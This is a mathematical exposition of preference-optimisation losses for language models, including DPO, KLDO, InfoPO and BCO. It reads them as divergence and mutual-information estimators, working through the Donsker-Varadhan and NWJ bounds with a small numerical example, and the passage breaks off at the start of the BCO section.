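# Mutual-information estimators and divergence surrogates in preference optimisation

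## Preference data, reward and the information measures involved

Preference optimisation is a stage of language-model training that follows pre-training. It uses comparisons in which a person or another model reads two completions of the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then makes completions like the preferred ones more probable relative to those like the rejected ones. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons with a classification loss and no separate reward model.

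In 2025, several papers reinterpreted these losses using information theory. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang et al., 2025) argued that the common losses estimate a divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between preferred and dispreferred completions. *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge et al., 2025) and *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun et al., 2025) started from mutual information, a measure of how much one random variable reveals about another. Each derived a new loss by replacing one estimator with another.

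### The data and the two models

A preference dataset consists of triples (x, y⁺, y⁻), where x is a prompt, y⁺ is the preferred completion and y⁻ is the dispreferred one. The policy, π, is the language model being trained. It gives completion y the probability π(y | x), the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy, usually of the model after supervised fine-tuning, with which training compares the policy. In the standard recipe from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), human labellers choose between two completions sampled from the reference model. In public datasets, the completions often come from some other model. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference on the preferred completions to bring it closer to the data.

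Without the pairing, preference data can be described by two distributions given the prompt, D+ over preferred completions and D- over dispreferred ones. M is their equal mixture. The overlap between D+ and D- depends a good deal on the prompt. In Haldar and colleagues' model of ordinary preference data, the preferred completion for a harmful request is a refusal and the dispreferred one complies, so the two distributions overlap little. For a harmless request, both completions comply and differ only in quality.

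### From a reward to the log-ratio critic

The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, supposes that every completion has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one completion beating another depends only on the difference of their scores:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

RLHF fits r to the comparisons by maximum likelihood and then searches for the policy that maximises

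E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over completions sampled from the policy. The KL term, which the next part defines, charges the policy for drifting from the reference, and β > 0 sets the price. Without the charge the policy could wander into completions on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

DPO reaches a loss for the policy itself in three steps. The first solves the RLHF objective exactly. For a fixed prompt, a little algebra turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r), where

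π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is the sum over all completions that makes the probabilities add to one. Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when its two arguments coincide. The best policy is therefore π_r.

The second step reads that equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

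Nobody can evaluate Z(x) for a real language model, since it sums over every possible text. The third step removes it. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two completions of the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy in the place of π_r and maximising the likelihood of the observed choices yields the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] ).

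Each pair costs four log-probabilities, two from each model. The quantity that has taken over from the reward is

T(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. We call it the log-ratio critic because, in the information-theoretic interpretation, it serves as the critic, the estimation-theory term for a function that scores samples.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference gives every completion some probability, a log-ratio critic can represent any reward up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. The change of variables therefore loses no information about preferences. Because policy probabilities must sum to one, the average of exp(T/β) under the reference must equal one, which fixes the shift. This constraint doesn't affect DPO, because its loss ignores shifts, but it does matter for a loss that depends on the critic's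 absolute level.

### Three divergences and a mutual information

A small example makes the measures concrete. Take one prompt with three possible completions:

| Completion | D+ | D- | M | Density ratio D+/D- | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 6 | 1.79 |
| y₂ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| y₃ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 1/6 | −1.79 |

Labellers mostly like y₁ and dislike y₃, while y₂ turns up equally often on either side and so carries no information about preference.

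The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from D+ to D- is the average log density ratio over samples from D+:

KL(D+ ‖ D-) = Σ D+(y) log [D+(y) / D-(y)].

In the example, this KL divergence is 0.6 ln 6 + 0.3 ln 1 + 0.1 ln(1/6) = 0.5 ln 6 = 0.896 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two distributions gives the same value only because the example is symmetric; in general the two directions differ. KL has no upper bound, and it is infinite if some completion appears in D+ but never in D-.

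The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the mixture:

JS(D+, D-) = ½ KL(D+ ‖ M) + ½ KL(D- ‖ M).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693 nats, and is 0.198 nats in the example. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, here ½(0.5 + 0 + 0.5) = 0.5, and cannot exceed 1. If a single completion is equally likely to come from D+ or D-, the best possible guesser identifies its source with probability (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

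All three are f-divergences, which have the form Σ D-(y) · f(D+(y)/D-(y)) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Setting f(u) = u ln u gives KL, and f(u) = ½|u − 1| gives total variation. The tables in Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), *f-GAN*, and in Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), *f-GRPO & Beyond*, both list f(u) = u ln u − (u + 1) ln((u + 1)/2) as Jensen-Shannon, but that function gives twice the JS defined above, 0.396 in the example.

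Mutual information is itself a KL divergence. It compares the joint distribution of two variables with the distribution they would have if they were independent, so it is zero exactly when neither tells anything about the other. For preference data Xiao and colleagues take the completion Y and a binary label C, equal to 1 for preferred and 0 for dispreferred, and condition on the prompt X:

I(Y; C | X) = E KL( P(Y, C | x) ‖ P(Y | x) · P(C | x) ),

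with the expectation over prompts. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) works with the same quantity. When the two labels are equally common, as they are in paired data, the completion alone has distribution M, and the formula collapses to ½ KL(D+ ‖ M) + ½ KL(D- ‖ M). For a single prompt, then, the mutual information between completion and label is the JS divergence: 0.198 nats in the example, or 0.29 of the one bit that the label contains. The policy appears nowhere in this definition.

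The example also connects the reward with the density ratio. Suppose each pair consists of independent draws, one from D+ and one from D-. If a pair contains y₁ and y₃, the odds that y₁ is preferred are (0.6 × 0.6) to (0.1 × 0.1), or 36 to 1. Bradley-Terry gives the same odds if each completion's reward is its log density ratio, since e^(1.79 + 1.79) ≈ 36. Independence is an idealisation. When labellers compare two samples from the same model, the density ratio still rises with the reward but no longer equals its exponential.

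With these rewards, β = 1 and M as the reference, the policy that minimises the DPO loss gives the three completions probabilities of 0.854, 0.122 and 0.024. These differ from D+ because the optimum multiplies the reference by the density ratio and renormalises. It gives y₁ more probability than D+ does, and the uninformative y₂ falls from 0.30 to 0.12 only because y₁ gains probability. A smaller β exaggerates the effect. At β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the same calculation gives y₂ a probability of about 1 in 70 million.

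### Why the divergences need a critic

The sums are quick to compute for three completions, but text presents two separate obstacles. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, describe the first, which is that the sum runs over infinitely many strings, so practitioners sample instead. The simple estimator draws strings from one model and averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. It is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the KL divergence cannot. It still works for the penalty in the RLHF objective, because one can compute the probability of any given string under both the policy and the reference.

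The more serious obstacle is that D+ and D- are available only as collections of completions. We can sample from them by reading the dataset, but we cannot look up the probability of a completion under either, so we cannot compute the density ratio in any of the formulas above. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) encounters the same problem in comparing generated text with a text distribution whose log-probabilities are unavailable. The problem also applies to mutual information, because it is a KL divergence between distributions of the same kind.

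A variational bound gets round it, by way of a fact about convex functions that Nowozin and colleagues use in a form due to Nguyen and co-workers. Every suitable convex f has a conjugate f\*, defined by f\*(t) = sup over u of {ut − f(u)}, and it follows that f(u) ≥ tu − f\*(t) for any number t. Set u to the density ratio D+(y)/D-(y), let t be the value T(y) of some critic, multiply through by D-(y) and sum over completions. In the first term D-(y) cancels against the denominator of the ratio, which leaves

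D_f(D+ ‖ D-) ≥ E over D+ of [T(y)] − E over D- of [f\*(T(y))].

The right-hand side no longer contains the density ratio. Both remaining terms are averages of a known function over samples, one over preferred completions and one over dispreferred ones. Any admissible critic gives a valid lower bound, and the bound becomes an equality when T(y) = f′(D+(y)/D-(y)). Raising the right-hand side by gradient ascent on T therefore tightens the estimate of the divergence and also fits the critic to a function of the density ratio, which can't be computed directly. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) accordingly treats the estimation of mutual information as an optimisation over density ratios.

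Total variation needs the least arithmetic, because its bound is the difference between the two averages of T, with T restricted to the range from −½ to ½. A critic with values (½, 0, 0) on the three completions gives 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, which is a correct but loose bound. Changing its last value to −½ raises the bound to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the true total variation. The same method gives a different formula for KL, where the Donsker-Varadhan bound is a tighter alternative, and gives ordinary logistic classification for JS.

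In most uses of such bounds, the critic is a separate neural network that the user discards or keeps for measurement. Preference optimisation instead uses the log-ratio critic, whose only adjustable part is the policy, so fitting the critic to the data trains the language model. Haldar and colleagues build their KL-based loss, KLDO, by substituting this critic into the Donsker-Varadhan formula.

A surrogate is the objective that a sample-based method optimises in place of the true divergence or mutual information, and the choice of surrogate affects the fitted model. In a toy problem, Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians. With the same data and model, the fitted mean was about 1.03 under KL and 1.56 under reverse KL. Their setting differs from preference training because their generator is one of the two distributions being compared, whereas D+ and D-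 are fixed. In both settings, however, surrogates with different shapes affect the parameter updates differently. In preference training, the derivative of the loss with respect to the critic's value at a completion determines how much a gradient step pushes that completion's log-probability up or down.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can keep improving while both completions lose probability, provided the dispreferred one loses more. Xiao and colleagues found that the probability of preferred completions fell when they trained the open model Mistral-7B with DPO, and Lv and colleagues designed their own loss partly to counter this problem. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, attribute it to the dispreferred completions dominating the loss.

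## The Donsker-Varadhan bound and other surrogates for the KL divergence

The general recipe for f-divergences gives a valid lower bound on KL, but there is a tighter one. It comes from Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, mathematicians who were studying the long-run behaviour of Markov processes. For two distributions P and Q, and any critic T for which both averages are finite, the Donsker-Varadhan (DV) bound is

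KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ E over P of [T] − log E over Q of [exp(T)].

In preference training, P is D+ and Q is D-. The first term raises the bound when the critic gives high values to preferred completions. The second lowers it when the critic gives high values to dispreferred ones, and because of the exponential, a single very high value can dominate this term.

### Why the best critic is the log density ratio

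The proof that Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, give is short, and it also yields the exact size of the error. Fix a critic T and use it to reweight Q:

G(y) = Q(y) · exp(T(y)) / Z, where Z = E over Q of [exp(T)].

G is a proper distribution, since dividing by Z makes its probabilities add to one. Rearranging gives T(y) = log [G(y)/Q(y)] + log Z, so the right-hand side of the bound is just the average of log [G(y)/Q(y)] over samples from P. Subtracting it from KL(P ‖ Q) cancels Q and leaves

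KL(P ‖ Q) − (E over P of [T] − log Z) = E over P of log [P(y)/G(y)] = KL(P ‖ G).

The gap between the true divergence and the bound is the KL divergence from P to the reweighted Q. A KL divergence is never negative, which proves the bound. The gap is zero only when the reweighted Q equals P, which happens when T(y) = log [P(y)/Q(y)] + C for some constant C. C can take any value because adding a constant to the critic adds it to both terms of the bound, and it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

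In the three-completion example, the density ratios are 6, 1 and 1/6. A critic with values 1, 0 and −1 has mean 0.5 under D+, and its exponential has mean 0.793 under D-, so the bound is 0.5 − log 0.793 = 0.732. The critic ranks the completions correctly, but its values are too close to zero. It reweights D- to roughly (0.34, 0.38, 0.28), whereas D+ is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The KL divergence from D+ to this reweighted distribution is about 0.16, which is the amount by which the bound falls short of the true value, 0.896. If the critic instead equals the log density ratios, 1.79, 0 and −1.79, the mean exponential is 0.1 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 1. The logarithm of this mean is zero, and the bound equals 0.896.

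### MINE: from a divergence to a mutual information

Belghazi and colleagues turned this bound into an estimator of mutual information called MINE. Mutual information is a KL divergence, so the DV bound applies with the joint distribution of X and Z as P and the product of their marginals as Q. The critic is a neural network that takes a pair (x, z) and returns a number.

Each training step draws a batch of true pairs and then a batch from the product of marginals. The second batch needs no new data, since shuffling the z values among the pairs breaks the dependence and leaves each marginal unchanged. The step then evaluates the bound on the two batches and adjusts the network's parameters to increase it. On pairs of correlated Gaussians, whose mutual information is known, estimates from both MINE and an older nearest-neighbour method were almost indistinguishable from the true values in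 two dimensions. With twenty-dimensional variables, MINE was markedly more accurate than the older method.

The exponential term is the bound's main weakness in practice. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) attributes MINE's large variance to this term, and Belghazi and colleagues note that taking the logarithm of a minibatch average biases the gradient.

For preference data, MINE would take completion-label pairs and shuffle the labels. In the example, the pair (y₁, preferred) has joint probability 0.30, against 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 under the product of marginals, so the best critic assigns it log(0.30/0.175) = 0.54. With the preferred label, y₂ and y₃ get 0 and −1.25, and the dispreferred label reverses the order of the three values. The bound then reaches 0.198 nats, the mutual information computed earlier. Applied directly to D+ and D-, the same bound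 reaches 0.896 nats. These are different quantities, and which one the bound estimates depends on the samples in its second term, which are shuffled pairs for the mutual information and dispreferred completions for the divergence between D+ and D-.

Belghazi and colleagues also used MINE as a training signal for an image generator, rewarding it for mutual information between its output and part of its input. The mutual information itself can rise in that setting because the generator's parameters change the joint distribution. When the set of rated completions is fixed, the mutual information is fixed too, and a better critic only brings the bound closer to that value, which is 0.198 nats in the example.

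### The NWJ bound

The logarithm outside the average causes the minibatch bias, and a straight line can replace it. The logarithm is concave, so it lies below each of its tangents. The tangent at a point a > 0 gives

log x ≤ x/a + log a − 1, with equality only at x = a.

Setting x = Z and a = 1 turns log Z into Z − 1, and the DV bound becomes

KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ E over P of [T] − E over Q of [exp(T)] + 1.

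This is the NWJ bound, which Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008) derived by convex duality in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*. They use a positive function g in place of exp(T), so the bound is E over P of [log g] − E over Q of [g] + 1. It is largest when g = P/Q, so fitting g estimates the density ratio itself.

Papers print the bound in two equivalent forms, one with the tangent taken at a = 1 and the other at a = e. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, take it at a = e, which gives E over P of [T] − E over Q of [exp(T)]/e and a best critic of 1 + log [P(y)/Q(y)]. The general f-divergence recipe gives the same expression for f(u) = u ln u. Adding 1 to every value of the critic converts the a = 1 form into this one.

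For a given critic, the NWJ bound never exceeds the DV bound, because it differs only in replacing log Z with Z − 1, which is at least as large. The gap between the bounds is Z − 1 − log Z, which is zero only when Z = 1, so the best NWJ critic has no free constant. Shifting the log density ratio by C changes the bound to KL(P ‖ Q) + C − exp(C) + 1, which has its maximum only at C = 0. Poole and colleagues describe this as a requirement that the critic normalise itself.

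| Critic on y₁, y₂, y₃ | Mean of T under D+ | Mean of exp(T) under D- | DV bound | NWJ bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.5 | 0.793 | 0.732 | 0.707 |
| 1.79, 0, −1.79 | 0.896 | 1 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| 2.79, 1, −0.79 | 1.896 | 2.718 | 0.896 | 0.178 |

The last critic separates the completions exactly as well as the one above it. Only its level is wrong, but that error reduces the NWJ bound by four-fifths. A shift of 5 would reduce the bound to about −142, which is valid but useless.

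Mroueh, Melnyk and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Mutual Information Estimation*, make the tangent point adjustable by writing a = exp(η) and optimising η along with the critic. Setting η = 0 gives the NWJ bound. The best η is log Z, where the tangent touches the logarithm and the bound becomes DV. In their analysis, η acts as a Lagrange multiplier that forces the estimated density ratio to average one under Q. The two bounds therefore differ only in whether the ratio is normalised by the critic alone or by the critic and η together.

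That hardly matters in most applications, because a free-standing network can learn its own level. The log-ratio critic is more constrained because its level depends on the policy's probabilities, which must sum to one.

### KLDO: the DV bound as a loss

Haldar and colleagues put the log-ratio critic T = β log(π/π_ref) into the DV bound between D+ and D- and flip the sign, so that lowering the loss raises the bound:

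L_KLDO = −E over D+ of [T(x, y)] + log E over D- of [exp(T(x, y))].

The name stands for KL-divergence optimizer. The loss needs no pairs, since each average runs over one kind of completion. Its gradient is

∇L_KLDO = −E over D+ of [∇T] + E over D- of [exp(T) ∇T] / E over D- of [exp(T)].

The second term is an average of ∇T over dispreferred completions weighted in proportion to exp(T), which is the same as the average over the reweighted distribution G from the proof. The gradient is zero when G and D+ give the same average of ∇T, and if the critic is flexible enough, this means G = D+. To reduce the minibatch bias, Haldar and colleagues use MINE's moving average for the denominator.

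In the example, with β = 1 and M as the reference, the loss is minimised at the policy (0.854, 0.122, 0.024). The critic's values there are 0.89, −0.90 and −2.69, which are the log density ratios minus 0.90. Its mean under D+ is −0.004 and the mean of its exponential under D- is 0.407, so the loss is log 0.407 + 0.004 = −0.896. No policy could produce the unshifted log ratios, because the reference probabilities multiplied by 6, 1 and 1/6 sum to 2.46 rather than 1. Normalising them shifts the critic by −log 2.46 = −0.90, which doesn't change the DV bound because adding a constant to the critic leaves the bound the same.

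This policy also minimises the DPO loss when the two completions of a pair are independent draws. Haldar and colleagues show more generally that the best policy under KLDO is proportional to π_ref · (D+/D-)^(1/β), so a small β exaggerates the density ratio, as it does under DPO.

With more than one prompt, the free constant may not be enough to make the bound tight. The logarithm in the loss is outside the average over prompts, so the bound allows one free constant for the whole dataset, but normalisation sets a separate constant for each prompt. Suppose half the prompts are like the example and the other half have identical D+ and D-, so their completions carry no preference information. The average divergence is 0.448. The policy from the general formula stays at the reference on the second half, where the constant is 0 instead of −0.90, and the bound is only 0.350. A policy could recover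 the full 0.448 by also lowering the critic to −0.90 on the uninformative prompts, but it would have to move 59% of its probability on those prompts to text that appears in neither D+ nor D-, where the loss is never evaluated. Haldar and colleagues' statement that the minimum loss equals minus the KL divergence is therefore exact for one prompt, but for many prompts it holds only if the constants are equal or the policy can move probability to such text. A loss with a separate logarithm for each prompt would avoid the problem, though it would need many dispreferred completions per prompt.

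### InfoPO: the NWJ bound as a loss

Xiao and colleagues start from the NWJ bound with the same critic. Substituting T = log(π/π_ref), with β = 1, makes exp(T) simply the probability ratio π/π_ref, and the bound becomes

E over D+ of [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] − E over D- of [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + 1.

Training cannot change log π_ref or the 1. Dropping both and flipping the sign gives the InfoPO loss for a pair:

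L_InfoPO = −log π(y⁺ | x) + π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x).

The first term is the negative log-likelihood of the preferred completion, which is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning. The second is the ratio of the dispreferred completion's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. Xiao and colleagues write the loss for pairs, but each term depends on only one completion, so re-pairing the data would not change the average loss. The expression bounds KL(D+ ‖ D-) because its second average is over dispreferred completions rather than shuffled pairs. Xiao and colleagues instead present the loss as a bound on the mutual information between completion and label.

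The missing β matters for long completions, where small changes per token multiply. If every token of a 200-token completion becomes 5% less probable, the ratio falls to 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and the second term is almost zero. If every token becomes 5% more probable, the ratio is about 17,000. In KLDO with β = 0.1, the values of exp(T) are 0.36 and 2.7.

On the three-completion example the two losses no longer agree. Both policies below come from exact minimisation with β = 1 and M as the reference:

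| Loss | Best policy on y₁, y₂, y₃ | DV bound | NWJ bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLDO | 0.854, 0.122, 0.024 | 0.896 | 0.590 |
| InfoPO | 0.756, 0.199, 0.045 | 0.843 | 0.642 |

InfoPO never reaches 0.896 here, because the NWJ bound would need the unshifted log density ratios, which no normalised policy can supply with this reference. Its minimum is a compromise between matching the shape of those ratios and matching their level, and it lies nearer to D+ than the KLDO policy does. The first version of Haldar and colleagues' paper also gives a formula for the best policy under any f-divergence loss, which solves for the critic without the constraint and normalises afterwards. For the NWJ bound with β = 1, that procedure would return the KLDO policy, at which the bound is 0.590 instead of the attainable 0.642. The gap arises because normalising shifts the critic, and the NWJ bound changes under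 such shifts.

The choice of reference can remove the conflict. Xiao and colleagues' derivation draws the dispreferred completions from the reference model. The average of π/π_ref over samples from π_ref is the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is 1 for every policy. The second term is therefore constant in expectation, which leaves supervised fine-tuning on preferred completions, with D+ as the best policy. In the example, setting the reference to D- gives this result, and the NWJ bound reaches 0.896. KLDO at β = 1 also reduces to supervised fine-tuning, because its second term becomes log 1. In any finite sample the second term still acts on the particular completions drawn, but the expected loss contrasts good and bad completions only if the bad ones differ from the reference's ordinary output. They usually do when a labeller has picked the worse of two samples.

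When dispreferred completions are drawn from the reference, the expected loss is the forward divergence KL(D+ ‖ π) plus a constant. According to a theorem in the InfoPO paper, however, minimising the loss minimises the reverse divergence KL(π ‖ D+), which favours policies that concentrate on a few highly rated completions. Both divergences are zero when the policy equals D+, so the difference does not matter for a perfectly flexible model. If a model cannot match D+, the forward divergence would push it to cover everything in D+ rather than concentrate on a few completions.

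### Sensitivity when the distributions are far apart

Haldar and colleagues chose KL because they expect preferred and dispreferred completions to be well separated, and a surrogate that has stopped changing can't register further separation. KL has no ceiling, whereas the quantity that DPO estimates does. They define that quantity for any two distributions as

D_DPO(P ‖ Q) = sup over T of E log σ(T(v₁) − T(v₂)), with v₁ from P and v₂ from Q.

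It rises from −ln 2 for identical distributions towards 0 for perfectly separated ones.

They compared the DPO-induced quantity with the standard divergences by computing each between two unit-variance Gaussians, with means 0 and μ, for increasing μ. They plotted each quantity, rescaled to a maximum of 1, against accuracy, which they define as one minus the overlap of the two densities. Total variation, Jensen-Shannon and KL rose steadily along convex curves, while the DPO-induced quantity followed an S-shape, flattening at both ends. In a second plot, of the raw values against μ, the DPO-induced quantity saturated first.

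At μ = 4, the DPO-induced quantity has covered about 99% of its range, compared with 95% for total variation and 91% for Jensen-Shannon. KL is μ²/2 for these Gaussians, so it keeps growing, from 8 at μ = 4 to 18 at μ = 6. The DPO-induced quantity saturates early because it is based on comparing two samples, and it is easier to tell which of two samples came from which distribution than to identify the source of a single sample.

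The simulation is right about the divergences, but it trains no policy, so it gives weaker support to the claim that KL yields a better training loss. The rescaled plot doesn't clearly favour any divergence, because KL has no maximum and the shape of its curve depends on the largest μ included. More seriously, the surrogates can differ greatly in value and still have the same optimal policy. Haldar and colleagues prove that KLDO has the same optimal policy as BCO, a loss based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and in the example DPO shares it too. If KL's sensitivity helps, it must do so by changing the path training takes or the point where it stops, since the optimal policy is the same.

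The premise also fits harmful requests better than harmless ones. For harmless requests, D+ and D- may overlap heavily, and the absence of a ceiling then helps little.

In a finite dataset, long completions almost never repeat, so the preferred and dispreferred samples are disjoint even when D+ and D- overlap, and the KL divergence between the two samples is infinite. KLDO's loss then has no minimum, because a flexible enough policy can keep lowering it by driving the probabilities of the dispreferred completions towards zero. The InfoPO loss cannot fall below zero, because neither of its terms can be negative. Once a dispreferred completion is improbable, making it rarer barely lowers the InfoPO loss.

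## Jensen-Shannon surrogates and other bounded divergences

Unlike KL, the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is bounded above, by ln 2. For preference data, the JS divergence between D+ and D- is the amount of information that a completion carries about its label, so this information can't exceed ln 2.

### Why the JS divergence is a mutual information

Fix a prompt and flip a fair coin C. If C = 1, draw a completion Y from D+, and if C = 0, draw it from D-. The pair (y, 1) then has probability ½D+(y). The completion alone has distribution M, so if completion and label were independent, the same pair would have probability ½M(y). The pairs with label 1 contribute

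Σ ½D+(y) log [½D+(y) / ½M(y)] = ½ KL(D+ ‖ M)

to the mutual information. The pairs with label 0 contribute ½ KL(D- ‖ M) in the same way, and the two contributions add up to JS(D+, D-). With many prompts, I(Y; C | X) is the average of this divergence over prompts.

Mutual information is also the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the completion, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. A fair label starts with ln 2 nats of uncertainty, so the mutual information cannot exceed ln 2. In the three-completion example, a reader who sees y₁ or y₃ can name the label correctly with probability 6/7, which leaves 0.410 nats of uncertainty, while seeing y₂ leaves all 0.693. The average under M is 0.495 nats, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.495 = 0.198 nats. It reaches ln 2 only when no completion can carry both labels. If the two labels are not equally likely, the maximum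 is lower. For example, it is 0.325 nats when one completion in ten is preferred.

When both completions in a comparison are sampled from the same model, the mutual information between a completion and its preference label is far below the maximum of ln 2. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) gives the distribution of the completion at each rank when a fixed utility orders k independent samples. For k = 2, the winner has density 2F(y)p(y) and the loser 2(1 − F(y))p(y), where p is the model's distribution and F(y) is the share of its completions with lower utility. A completion at the 80th percentile of utility is therefore preferred with probability 0.8. Because percentiles are uniformly distributed, the label's average entropy given the completion is the binary entropy averaged over probabilities from 0 to 1, which is ½ nat. The mutual information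 is therefore ln 2 − ½ ≈ 0.193 nats for any prompt, model or utility without ties. Ties and inconsistent labelling can only lower it.

The running example, at 0.198, is just above this value, so it could not have come from such comparisons. Other ways of forming pairs give more information. Lv and colleagues train on UltraFeedback-Binarized, which pairs the best-scored of four completions with a random one of the other three. If the four were independent samples with consistent scores, the information would be about 0.30 nats.

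The identity holds only when the variables are the completion and its fair label and the distributions are D+ and D-. Elsewhere, the JS divergence is a substitute for mutual information. The usual substitute compares the joint distribution of two variables with the product of their marginals, as MINE does, but uses JS instead of KL. In the example, this compares true completion-label pairs with shuffled ones and gives a JS divergence of 0.053 nats, while the mutual information is still 0.198 nats. The two numbers are easy to confuse because both are JS divergences involving completions and labels.

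### Logistic classification as an estimator

The general variational bound yields a JS estimator that turns out to be an ordinary classifier. For the function f(u) = u ln u − (u + 1) ln((u + 1)/2), which gives twice the JS divergence, the conjugate is f\*(t) = −log(2 − e^t), defined for t below ln 2. Substituting t = log(2q), with q between 0 and 1, turns the bound into

2 JS(D+, D-) ≥ ln 4 + E over D+ of [log q(y)] + E over D- of [log(1 − q(y))].

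Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025), in *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, use this substitution for true and shuffled pairs, and here q(y) is a classifier's probability that y is preferred. The two averages are the log-likelihoods of correct labels. If L_CE is the classifier's cross-entropy on data with equally many labels of each kind, dividing by two gives

JS(D+, D-) ≥ ln 2 − L_CE.

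Writing q = σ(s) for an unrestricted score s gives the form that f-GAN and Deep InfoMax, a representation-learning method by Hjelm and colleagues, made familiar:

−E over D+ of [log(1 + e^(−s))] − E over D- of [log(1 + e^s)].

The maximum of this expression is 2 JS(D+, D-) − ln 4. The classifier that attains it has q = D+/(D+ + D-), so its score is the log density ratio, log(D+/D-). For any other classifier, the bound on JS is below the true value by the average KL divergence from the true label probabilities to the predicted ones.

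Haldar and colleagues print the JS formula with a minus sign before the second average, as E_P[ln T] − E_Q[ln(1 − T)]. The sign should be a plus, as it is in the next line of their proof, and the error doesn't affect their results. With the minus sign, the expression has no finite maximum, because −ln(1 − T) grows without limit as T approaches 1.

In the example, the scores 1.79, 0 and −1.79 give a cross-entropy of 0.495 and a JS bound of 0.198, which is the exact value. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 give a bound of 0.166. The level of the scores matters, as it does for the NWJ bound, but errors lower the JS bound much less, because the logistic penalty grows linearly with the error in a large score while the NWJ penalty grows exponentially. Adding 1 to the correct scores lowers the JS bound to 0.118. Adding 5 lowers it to −1.38, whereas the NWJ bound would fall to about −142.

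### A guaranteed minimum for KL

Many users of JS objectives would prefer to maximise the KL-based mutual information and choose JS because it trains more steadily. According to Dorent and colleagues, the justification was for some time empirical: Hjelm and colleagues generated random discrete distributions and found that the JS version correlated well with the true mutual information. Dorent and colleagues prove a general relation,

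KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ Ξ(JS(P, Q)),

where Ξ is a strictly increasing function. It has no closed form, but its inverse does. A KL value of −log ν corresponds to a JS value of

ln 2 − ½ [log(1 + ν) − ν log(ν/(1 + ν))].

The proof uses a 2011 theorem by Harremoës and Vajda, which shows that the pairs of values two f-divergences can take together, over all distributions, form the convex hull of the pairs that two biased coins can produce. This reduces the problem to two numbers, the coins' biases. The lowest KL for a given JS occurs when one coin always lands heads and the other lands heads with probability ν, which gives the formula. These coins attain the bound, so no better bound of this kind exists.

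In the example, a JS divergence of 0.198 implies that KL(D+ ‖ D-) is at least 0.630; the true value is 0.896. For the shuffled pairs, a JS divergence of 0.053 implies at least 0.158 nats of mutual information; the true value is 0.198. Dorent and colleagues also give a smooth approximation to Ξ, based on the logit function, that is convenient for optimisation. It is not a guaranteed lower bound, because it can exceed Ξ, as it does in the first case, where it gives 0.676 instead of 0.630.

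A larger JS divergence raises the minimum possible KL divergence, but a small JS divergence does not limit how large KL can be. Suppose P gives two completions the probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and Q always produces the first. The JS divergence is 0.0035 nats, while KL(P‖Q) is infinite. The actual KL may therefore rise or fall as JS increases. The lower bound still rules out a high JS with a negligible KL, which a correlation in simulated examples would not.

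Preference training on a fixed dataset cannot change either divergence, but the theorem lets us use a classifier's cross-entropy on held-out completions to calculate a lower bound, up to sampling error, on the KL divergence between preferred and dispreferred completions. The training loss cannot replace the held-out loss, because a flexible model can memorise the labels.

### BCO: preferred against dispreferred completions

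BCO, or binary classifier optimisation, uses the log-ratio critic T as the classifier's score, after subtracting a constant δ:

L_BCO = −E over D+ of [log σ(T − δ)] − E over D- of [log σ(δ − T)].

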